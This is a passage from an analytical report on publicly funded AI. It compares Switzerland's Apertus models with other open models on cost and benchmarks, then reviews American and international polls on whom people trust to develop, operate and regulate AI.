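The best-documented recent public example is Switzerland's Apertus, which two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It is part of their research programme, the Swiss AI Initiative, which started with more than 10 million hours of processor time on the Alps supercomputer. The programme also has a grant of 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. If an hour on one processor is worth about $2.50, the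 computing time and the grant are together worth roughly $50 million, only part of which went to Apertus.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe the first version of Apertus, released in September 2025. They trained the larger model, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the compute used for GPT-4, released two and a half years earlier, and about a seventy-fifth of the estimated compute for Grok 4, released two months earlier.

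The team published the model's weights, code, training data and partly trained versions. Most companies that let people download their models' weights keep the training data secret. The team also excluded from its training data any websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to use them, including pages collected before the owners objected.

Money and compute explain much of the gap between Apertus and the frontier, but not all of it. Meta had trained a Llama 3.1 model of the same size on about the same amount of text over a year earlier, so it used similar compute. Before the developers turned these models into assistants, Llama scored 75.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Apertus scored 65.2%. The gap was slightly wider on a multilingual version of the test, at 69.8% to 58.2%, so it seems unlikely that Apertus trailed only because the Swiss team devoted about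 40% of its training text to languages other than English.

The data rules are another possible cause, though Schlag (2026) reports in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that the opt-outs removed only 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. Excluding restrictively licensed books and articles may have mattered more. Meta also had years more experience.

### Apertus 1.5 and its rivals

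The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. It had trained the 70-billion-weight model on another 2 trillion tokens and taught it to understand images and sound. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, compare it with other models whose weights anyone can download. The scores below are percentages, with each model answering without extended reasoning:

| Model | Developer | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH) | Code (HumanEval) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
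|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | Swiss public institutions | 70.1 | 27.8 | 46.6 | 65.1 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Swiss public institutions | 76.5 | 52.9 | 70.3 | 87.8 |
| EuroLLM 22B | EU-funded consortium | 69.0 | 38.0 | 51.6 | 71.2 |
| K2-V2 70B | State-backed university in Abu Dhabi | 88.1 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 31.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | American non-profit | 80.1 | 65.3 | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 87.6 | 59.9 | 85.0 | 90.2 |
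| Qwen3.5 27B | Alibaba | 89.5 | 74.9 | 96.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 90.5 | 78.7 | 92.0 | 90.9 |

Apertus improved a lot in ten months, but it still scores lower on all four tests than Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024. The models from Google and Alibaba score higher with less than half as many weights, and neither is its developer's strongest.

Results from other public and non-profit models make it hard to blame public funding or openness for Apertus's weaker performance. K2-V2 beats Llama 3.3 on knowledge and mathematics, though it is bad at following instructions. K2-V2 and OLMo also have publicly available data and methods. The Allen Institute for AI used about 1.4 million processor-hours to train OLMo, compared with around 6 million for the first Apertus, yet OLMo outperforms Apertus 1.5 on knowledge, mathematics and code. Skill and choice of data evidently matter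 a lot, regardless of who funds the model.

Switzerland also has more hardware than the comparison with Grok suggests. Its Alps supercomputer has 10,752 suitable processors, which could supply 94 million processor-hours in a year if they did nothing else. At the speed of the first Apertus run, that would be about 10²⁶ operations, as much as Anthropic has used for most of its frontier models. Breakdowns would lower the total, and a frontier developer also needs much more compute for experiments before the main run.

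Alps is a national supercomputer, so it also has to serve climate scientists and physicists. Xu and colleagues used about 2 million processor-hours for the main training runs of version 1.5 and had 9 million for the whole project. For about two weeks, another scientific project needed the entire machine, and they could train only at night and on weekends, a restriction no frontier company would accept.

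Switzerland's Apertus is meant to be a model that organisations can inspect and run themselves. CSCS (2026) quotes Schlag, one of the project's leaders, as saying that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive official documents, and a newspaper in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Singapore's SEA-LION project has adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages.

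Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times, but that its team knows of only about 70 outside deployments. A Zurich agency that tested it for answering citizens' questions has not yet used it for clients. An engineer at a firm that uses Apertus estimates that the first version was two years behind the best American models at launch. Schlag said in May that Apertus 2.0, which could be up to ten times larger, was due in 2026, but the official roadmap now gives 2027.

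Apertus is therefore a fairly successful public option, but it is poor evidence about how a state-led race to the frontier would go, because nobody asked the Swiss team to attempt one. A government that spent a thousand times as much could do far better or could spend the money badly.

### Few cases, and mostly famous ones

People choose cases like these after they know the outcome, and Falcon 9 is famous because it worked. NASA's other original partner in the cargo programme, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise enough private money, and NASA dropped it in 2007 after paying it about $32 million. SpaceX nearly failed too, since the first three Falcon 1 launches were failures. Anyone studying private rockets in early 2008 would have reached a gloomier conclusion. A fair average would also include the many private AI start-ups that closed without producing a useful model.

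The projects also differ in many ways besides ownership. SLS is a bigger rocket than Falcon 9, Celera started eight years after the public project, and Apertus had a tiny budget. Only Williams's study came close to holding everything else equal, and it measured the effect of restricting access to finished results, not of running a laboratory.

The lack of evidence on safety is a more serious gap, because the case for state-led AI depends so much on safety. Williams counted papers and diagnostic tests, NASA's estimators looked at costs, and the language-model tests mostly measured correct answers. The Space Shuttle is a better guide to how a public agency handles danger. On the night before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working. NASA had no shareholders, but its managers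 were behind schedule and under pressure to launch, and they objected to the warning. Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The seals failed and all seven astronauts died.

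## Whom do Americans trust to build and run powerful AI?

When pollsters ask Americans whom they trust to develop AI, scientists usually come first. Companies and the government rank lower, in an order that varies from poll to poll. Much of this variation comes from whether pollsters asked about building AI, operating it or making decisions about it, and from the very different lists of institutions they offered.

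### Universities and the military in 2018

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) describes an early survey of 2,000 American adults, which the polling firm YouGov conducted in June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe worked at an Oxford centre for AI governance, so they had an interest in showing that the subject mattered, but no obvious stake in which institution the public trusted most. Each person rated how much confidence they had in five institutions "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". The five were picked at random from a list of 15, so about 670 people rated each institution.

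Half the public had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and 49% had as much in the US military. Technology companies followed at 44%. Intelligence agencies and non-profits, which then included OpenAI, were at a similar level. Federal and state governments and the United Nations ranked lower. Facebook came last, and more than four in ten people had no confidence in it. Its chief executive had testified to Congress about the misuse of users' data two months before the survey, but Zhang and Dafoe had already found unusually low trust in Facebook in a 2017 pilot survey.

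Zhang and Dafoe also asked about confidence in institutions to "manage the development and use of AI". 41% of respondents expressed confidence in technology companies and 26% in the federal government. This question didn't include the military or university researchers, so the results don't show whether people who trusted the military to build AI also wanted it to manage what others built.

Zhang and Dafoe found that trust in an institution did not predict support for developing AI, whereas people who trust the scientists and regulators responsible for genetically modified food are more willing to accept it. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result is only suggestive. Still, it gives a government little reason to expect that putting a trusted institution in charge of AI would increase public support for the technology.

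AI researchers' preferences were very different from the public's. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They asked how far respondents would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal). The researchers gave the UN an average of 1.74, while the American public had given it 1.06. The US military averaged 0.73 among researchers working in the United States and 1.56 among the public. The researchers most trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations such as CERN, which both averaged above 2.

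Nationality may explain part of the gap over the UN, because the researchers came from many countries. The two surveys also used slightly different questions, and only 17% of the invited researchers took part. But the gap over the military is large, and it matters for a national project. Although the public might have welcomed a military laboratory in 2018, 31% of the researchers said they would resign or threaten to if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

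### RAND's question about who should operate AI

The 2018 survey is now mostly of historical interest, since universities can no longer afford to train frontier models and OpenAI is a company. RAND's survey of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 is more relevant because it concerned "increasingly capable" systems. RAND, a non-profit that does a lot of research for the US government, paid for this work from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

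Sargent and colleagues first asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee AI that rivals or exceeds human abilities. On a scale from 0 to 10, 48% of people answered 10 and 78% answered at least 6. The next question was "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents had to choose one of seven answers, which appeared in random order:

- a foreign government
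- a multinational partnership
- a public-private partnership
- private firms
- the US government
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

The most common answer was "none of the above". Multinational and public-private partnerships came next, and more than half of the people who named an arrangement chose one of these two. Private firms and the US government had moderate support. Because the more popular partnership had over a quarter of the answers that named an arrangement, and "none" was more common, roughly a fifth of the sample or more must have answered "none".

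Respondents who took the question literally and chose a multinational partnership wanted several countries to operate the models together, as in a CERN for AI. That is a much bigger commitment than international inspections, although Sargent and colleagues treat the answers as views on oversight.

Some people may also have misunderstood the option "multinational partnership." "Multinational" often describes companies, and the question did not say the partners would be governments, so a person could have chosen this option while imagining Google working with Samsung.

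A more serious gap is that the list contained no university, scientific body or non-profit, even though the question about monitoring had just suggested a non-profit as one possible overseer. Anyone who wanted scientists to run AI had to choose either "none" or a partnership that might not include scientists.

### Leading the world and sharing control

The preference for partnerships is surprising because the same people wanted the United States to lead. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. Another 13% chose the midpoint, 5, and about 15% chose a lower number. The same share, 72%, rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or more.

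RAND calls this a "resounding yes" to the view that the United States must win the AI race, which is a little strong because a 6 is only just above the midpoint. In June 2026, Pew Research Center used words instead of a numerical scale. Most Americans said US leadership was at least somewhat important, but fewer than half felt strongly about it: 43% called it extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important.

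People can also want the United States to lead a partnership. In the 2025 Gallup survey, a broad coalition of allies was the most popular way to develop AI. But Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* describes a poll of 2,036 people from January and February 2026, in which support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% if it meant the United States would cede control. RAND mentioned no such trade-off, so its result probably overstates how many people would accept a multinational project once they learned that other countries could outvote their own.

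### What concern about China changes

Sargent and colleagues then used a regression to work out what kind of person chose each answer. Their method, a multinomial logit, compares the odds of choosing each arrangement with the odds of choosing "none of the above". For the US government, the equation is:

ln(P(US government) / P(none)) = a + 0.135 × concern about China + other terms

The other terms cover people's views on monitoring and US leadership, and their age, income and sex. Each extra point of concern about China multiplies the odds of choosing the US government over "none" by e^0.135, or about 1.14. If someone who rates their concern at 5 is equally likely to choose either, an otherwise similar person who rates it at 10 would be about twice as likely to choose the government as "none".

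The table converts all the coefficients for these attitudes in the same way. It leaves out changes that could easily be due to chance.

| Change in the odds of choosing this over "none", per extra point | Wants AI monitored | Wants the US to lead | Worries about China leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | +12% | +26% | +14% |
| Private firms | −9% | +19% | +11% |
| Public-private partnership | No clear change | +28% | No clear change |
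| Multinational partnership | +23% | +18% | No clear change |
| Foreign government | −31% | +27% | No clear change |
| No oversight necessary | −27% | +31% | No clear change |

People who worried more about China were more likely to choose an American operator, but the increase was about the same for the government and for private firms. They seem to want an American operator, but not specifically the government, although supporters of a national project often argue that competition with China requires the state to take charge.

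People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose every named option, even a foreign government. Sargent and colleagues explain that these people were more likely to have a preference at all. People who wanted more monitoring were more likely to choose multinational partnerships and the US government, and less likely to choose private firms.

Men's odds of choosing private firms or a public-private partnership over "none" were about two and a half times women's. People in households earning $50,000 or more were more likely than those in the poorest households to choose either kind of partnership. These results don't prove that the attitudes caused the choices, since the same underlying reasons may lead someone both to trust the US government and to worry more about China.

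### When scientists are on the list

The Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, did offer scientists as an option. Cicero Institute's *2025 National Artificial Intelligence Poll* (2025) covered 1,170 likely voters between 6 and 10 February 2025. The question was "Who do you trust most to develop advances in AI technology", followed by three choices:

| Answer | All voters | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
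|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentialed scientists and researchers | 38% | 30% | 36% | 49% |
| Technology corporations | 23% | 32% | 17% | 19% |
| None of them | 17% | 17% | 23% | 13% |
| Unsure or no opinion | 16% | 15% | 20% | 12% |
| Government | 6% | 7% | 4% | 7% |

This is the most direct of these polls on who should build AI, and the government did badly. Only 7% of Republicans chose it, even though their party had just won the White House. The poll's sponsor, the Cicero Institute, has an interest in the matter. It favours market-based policies, and its founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded Palantir, which sells AI software to the government.

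The wording also favored the scientists, since "credentialed" is a compliment and neither of the other choices had one. More importantly, the choices overlap, though the question implies they are separate. Scientists need someone to employ them and pay for their chips, and most of those who build frontier models work for companies. A voter who chose scientists could have been thinking of a university, a national laboratory or Google DeepMind.

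People can choose scientists without being hostile to companies. In the same poll, 50% wanted it to be easier for companies to develop AI that helps find cures for rare diseases, and 10% wanted it to be harder. That question mentioned a benefit and no risk, which probably inflated support.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults about much more powerful systems. The survey ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers to "Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI". For both expert-level and superhuman AI, the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, and the companies developing the technology came fourth. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public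 Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), about half of adults favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation.

Companies did better among people who knew less about what AI can already do. The 15% of respondents who scored lowest on the pollsters' test of this knowledge ranked the companies first, but that group had only about 300 people, so its exact ranking is uncertain.

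The institute that sponsored the survey is campaigning to ban superintelligence until it is reliably safe and has public support (Hardin 2026, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Respondents read that critics warned of "extreme risks" from superhuman AI, but also that supporters expected enormous benefits. A body that decides whether to develop AI may never build any, so the answers are better evidence of who Americans think should have a veto than of who they think should run a laboratory.

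A much larger survey had a similar result. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. The question was whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used:

- independent experts: 43%
- the federal government: 20%
- international bodies: 20%
- state and local government: 19%
- AI companies: 15%

Anthropic supports compulsory independent testing and government power to block dangerous models, and the results help make that case, although as an AI company it had no obvious reason to want companies in last place. The huge sample reduces random error to less than one percentage point, but it doesn't correct for the vagueness of "independent experts", whom respondents could imagine as anyone they liked.

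### The same opinions, different winners

Some pollsters let people rate every institution, and others ask them to choose one. The two methods can produce different winners even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 100 people rate three institutions from 0 to 3, where 2 means a fair amount of trust. When asked to choose one, they pick their favourite, or "none" if they gave no institution at least a 2.

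| Number of people | Companies | Scientists | Government | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Companies |
| 26 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Government |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Scientists |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

When Americans are asked to choose one group, 30% choose companies, 26% the government, 20% scientists and 24% "none". When they rate each group separately, 76% have at least a fair amount of trust in scientists, 50% in companies and 26% in the government. Scientists move from last to first because many people who prefer another group still trust them.

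The result also depends on how the poll divides the options. If the pollster replaced "companies" with two equally popular firms, each would get 15% and the government would win. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 divided the government in roughly this way. When asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The industry came first, but 61% of voters chose some part of government.

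Even polls that allow several answers can seem to conflict. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports the early 2026 survey that Axios described, in which 71% trusted independent experts to govern AI, 61% trusted technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. In Anthropic's survey a few weeks earlier, only 15% trusted AI companies, and public opinion can't have moved that far so quickly.

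Fathom's four figures add up to 220%, so respondents trusted an average of 2.2 of the four institutions. Anthropic's five add up to 117%, an average of about 1.2. Anthropic's survey evidently set a higher bar for trust, or its respondents thought it did. "Technology companies" may also sound better than "AI companies", because it brings to mind firms that make phones and run online shops. Zhang and Dafoe found a related effect in 2018, when people trusted "tech companies" more than any individual company on the list.

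Fathom also has an interest in the ranking. Its *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* connects the results to state bills on independent verification of AI products, which would give outside experts a formal role.

Even the government can look popular when a poll offers only two choices. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked more than 1,600 Americans whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety. About twice as many chose the government (*What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026). People may trust the government to judge safety, which is a regulator's job, but not to build AI. The poll also didn't offer scientists as an option.

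Ratings are more useful than a single choice for decisions about a national project, because a government needs an operator that most people can accept. If a survey asks people only for their favourite, it doesn't show whether an institution they didn't pick is their second choice or one they detest.

### What "none" may mean

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion or declining to answer. Their regression gives some support for this, since people who cared less about American leadership were more likely to choose it. Many Americans also had no view on such questions in 2018. Zhang and Dafoe cite another survey from that year in which half of respondents did not know, or would not say, who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed. About one in five of their own respondents answered "don't know" about less familiar organisations such as CERN. Between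 10% and 13% had no answer even on whether AI needs careful management, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

But "none" can also mean that a respondent has considered the institutions and distrusts them all. The Cicero Institute offered both "none of them" and "unsure", and almost equal numbers chose each. RAND offered no "don't know", so its "none" group probably includes both people who distrust every institution and people who are unsure. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, even among the people who knew most about AI, 26% trusted nobody for guidance on its safety.

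Others may have meant that nobody should run such a system because nobody should build it. In the same survey, 17% of adults said developers should never create expert-level AI, and 30% said the same about superhuman AI. Undecided people may come to trust a new institution if it performs well, but people who oppose the technology will probably object to any operator.

### Confidence in institutions generally

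Most respondents had probably given little thought to who should operate a frontier model, so they may have fallen back on their general opinion of each institution. The 2018 results seem consistent with this. In a 2016 Pew survey that Zhang and Dafoe cite, large majorities had confidence in the military and in scientists to act in the public interest, while 73% had little or no confidence in elected officials. The 2018 ranking for AI was much the same, though neither the army nor most university scientists had earned a reputation for building it.

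"The government" is a poor answer option in a poll because some people will think of Congress and others of the armed forces or NASA. In Fathom's survey, federal agencies scored 14 points higher than elected officials. Ratings also differ greatly between agencies. In YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), a February survey of 1,063 adult citizens, 52% called NASA trustworthy and 12% untrustworthy, compared with 30% and 21% for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Considerably more than 6% might have chosen government in the Cicero poll if the question had named NASA or a national laboratory, although a popular agency could lose some support by taking on a frightening technology.

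Opinions of the government also depend on who is running it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. A state laboratory would have to keep the public's trust through several changes of president.

Trust in scientists is less sensitive to elections but still differs by party. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. That fits the Cicero poll, where Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to choose scientists.

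People also judge AI scientists more harshly than scientists in general, according to 2025 research from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Similarly, only 19% of Americans thought scientists understood the health effects of genetically modified food very well, even though scientists were among the most trusted groups in the country. A public AI laboratory could not count on people's goodwill towards science as a whole, particularly if it recruited most of its staff from AI companies.

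## Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

Most Americans have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (67%), and most have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly (59%). These figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

### Why the parties changed places

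Pew had asked the same questions in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Overall confidence has changed little since then, despite large shifts within each party. The table shows the share of people with little or no confidence, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| | 2024 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government to regulate AI** | | | |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
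| Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| All adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |
| **Companies to use AI responsibly** | | | |
| Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |
| All adults | 59% | 59% | 0 |

The obvious explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party holds the presidency. This fits the results of a similar question Pew asked in March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration, when 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, more than trusted the United States. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order by then but had done little else on AI, so most Democrats were probably not reacting to his AI policy.

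The same thing happens abroad. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in most of the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 global survey, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. If the two American parties simply swap levels of trust when the presidency changes hands, overall trust should stay about the same, and it roughly has. In Fox News polls, 39% of voters were confident in federal regulation of AI in 2023 and 36% in 2026 (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

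The presidency explains only part of the change, though. Distrust of companies fell by 7 points among Republicans and rose by 6 among Democrats, even though the 2024 election did not change who ran Google or OpenAI. Each party's feelings about AI in general had evidently changed. Subtracting the changes in distrust of companies from the changes in distrust of government leaves 14 of the Democrats' 20 points, but only 2 of the Republicans' 9. This probably understates the effect of the presidency, because some people may judge the companies by how well their executives get on with Trump.

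Democrats were also growing more worried about AI long before Trump returned to office. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, under a Democratic president, and reached 51% in June 2025.

Another explanation, from The Next Web (2026), is that the public had noticed the lack of a coherent federal framework and a scrapped executive order. But the lack of a framework should have lowered Republicans' confidence too, and it rose. If the order is the one Trump declined to sign in May 2026, his decision also came too late to affect a February survey.

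Partisanship therefore explains the gap between the parties fairly well, but not why confidence is so low among supporters of both. Even with their own president in office, 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in 2024 and 61% of Republicans lacked it in 2026. A change of president would probably raise confidence among one party's supporters, lower it among the other's, and leave most of the country unconvinced.

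AI is still less partisan than most issues. In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only about half of each party's supporters trusted their own party more on AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

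The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled various issues better than he had. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest on any issue in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 points or more.

### Wanting rules from a government they distrust

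Although Americans have low confidence in the government, most think it has done too little to regulate AI. In the same Annenberg survey, of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 65% said it had done too little and only 8% said it had done too much. Among Democrats, 77% said too little, as did 53% of Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. In June and July, 68% of those surveyed said too little, though the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

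Other polls had similar results. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten also said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, which is more direct evidence of support for regulation than concern about AI's pace. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which 74% wanted the government to do more to regulate AI.

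Many people who want more regulation must also distrust the regulator. Pew and Annenberg interviewed Americans at about the same time. If 67% lack confidence in the government and 65% want it to do more, at least 32% must hold both views, because the two groups add up to 132% of the population. Among Democrats, the figures are 74% and 77%, so at least half hold both views. The true overlap is probably larger.

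The two views may often be a single complaint, since someone who thinks the government lets AI companies do as they please will say both that it has done too little and that they have no confidence in it. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that there was "no handling of the issue" under Trump. Stewart wanted protection for children and privacy, but did not expect Democrats to do better. If most people distrusted the government because they feared that officials would meddle, far more than 8% would say that it had already regulated too much.

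It can also be reasonable to want a regulator that will probably do a bad job. Suppose good regulation would bring a benefit *B*, bad regulation would do harm *H*, and a voter thinks the chance of getting good regulation is *p*. Regulation is worth trying if

pB > (1 − p)H

A voter who puts *p* at only 30% should still want regulation if the benefit of regulating well is more than about 2.3 times the harm of regulating badly. For anyone who fears a catastrophe from AI, the benefit will easily exceed that threshold. The alternative is to rely on companies, which most Americans don't trust either.

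This reasoning predicts that people who are more afraid of AI will want more regulation, and they do. Among people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country, 83% told Annenberg that the government had done too little. But 43% of those who expected a very positive effect said the same, so fear is not the only motive.

People may also have different parts of the government in mind. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% said the federal government should take the lead, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure. Democrats had less confidence in the federal government than Republicans did, but more of them wanted it to lead (57% to 47%). They may have been thinking of Congress or a future president. Others may want the government to require safety tests but not to run them. The advocacy group Public Citizen cites a poll in which 72%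 said independent experts should test AI products, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

Support for regulation is broad, but some of it may be weakly held. Another 2025 survey, covering all 50 states, asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Stanford HAI reports that 41% nationally said not far enough, 27% said too far, and about a third were not sure. In every state, more people said not far enough than too far. In Annenberg's survey, only 1% had no opinion on whether the government had done too little, so some of the 65% who said it had might have chosen "not sure" if the question had encouraged that answer.

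### Trust in regulators around the world

People outside the United States also want AI regulated. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that about 70% thought AI needed regulation, and Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that only 43% thought existing rules were adequate.

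People in most countries trust their own authorities to regulate AI more than Americans trust theirs. Two large surveys measured this trust in early 2025. Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 people in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The table gives the percentage who did, for a selection of countries.

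| | Own country (Pew) | Own government (Ipsos) | EU (Pew) | US (Pew) | China (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 65 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 76 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Germany | 70 | 49 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Canada | 64 | 40 | 57 | 33 | 17 |
| Hungary | 56 | 33 | 56 | 56 | 43 |
| Nigeria | 46 | not asked | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| United States | 44 | 31 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Japan | 41 | 32 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
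| Argentina | 33 | 61 | 31 | 35 | 39 |
| Greece | 22 | not asked | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| All countries | 55 (median) | 54 (average) | 53 (median) | 37 (median) | 27 (median) |

In Pew's survey, trust in one's own country to regulate AI was highest in India and lowest in Greece. In the Ipsos survey, Singapore ranked first at 81% and the United States last at 31%. Stanford HAI based its statement that Americans trusted their government least of any country surveyed on the Ipsos result, but in Pew's survey, Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan all ranked below the United States.

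The two surveys also disagree widely about some individual countries. In Argentina, 61% trusted their government to regulate AI in the Ipsos survey, but only 33% trusted their country to do so in Pew's. In Hungary, the figures were 33% in the Ipsos survey and 56% in Pew's. Across the 21 countries in both surveys, the correlation between the results is only about 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without India and Indonesia, it falls to about zero. Small differences in rank between countries therefore mean very little.

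The wording may explain some of this. Hungarians or Canadians could trust their country's courts and civil service but dislike the politicians in office, and so give Pew a more trusting answer than they give Ipsos. The samples also differ. Pew telephoned people in most rich countries and interviewed them face to face in ten others, including India, Argentina and Nigeria. Ipsos interviews people mostly online, as the University of Melbourne and KPMG did. In poorer countries, online surveys miss people without internet access and include too many young, urban and well-educated people. Stanford HAI notes this problem in the Melbourne study's Nigerian sample.

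None of these methods can ensure that people feel free to answer honestly. Neither Pew nor Ipsos has published a figure for how much Chinese people trust their own government to regulate AI. The Melbourne study did include China, along with Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, but people there may be wary of telling a stranger that they distrust the authorities. The same caution could somewhat raise reported trust in Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959. High trust in such countries may be genuine, but direct questions cannot show how much of it is.

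In the Ipsos survey, on average, 54% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) concludes that people are more likely to trust governments than business on AI. But the six-point gap is small, and the two questions asked about different responsibilities.

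### Trust in the EU, the United States and China

The EU is the most trusted of the three big regulators, though few frontier developers are based there. A median of 53% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. In some countries, people trusted the EU more than their own country. In Greece, for example, 38% trusted the EU and 22% trusted Greece.

Trust varied widely between countries, which the medians don't show. Trust in China ranged from 7% in Japan to 79% in Nigeria, and trust in the United States ranged from 21% in France to 79% in Nigeria. Nigerians trusted all three foreign regulators much more than they trusted their own country. People in Indonesia and South Africa trusted China more than the United States.

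These results are a problem for a single American project that claimed to act for the whole democratic world. Only 33% of Canadians and Germans trusted the United States to regulate AI, and the United States would be asking them to trust it to build and control the most powerful system as well. But Pew did the interviews between January and April 2025, as Trump was taking office, and the results might be different under another president. Foreigners, like Americans, seem to judge American regulation by who is president. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted the United States on AI, compared with 15% on the left.

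### Why countries differ

Economic optimism may be one cause of trust in government. Ipsos found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, also tended to have the highest hopes that it would help their economies, and people there trusted their governments more than average. But Japan's government was among the least trusted, even though Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of Japanese people in a survey by Ipsos and Google expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated.

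In 19 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. The gap was largest in Greece, where 51% of those who were more excited trusted their country, compared with 23% of those who were equally excited and concerned and 16% of those who were more concerned.

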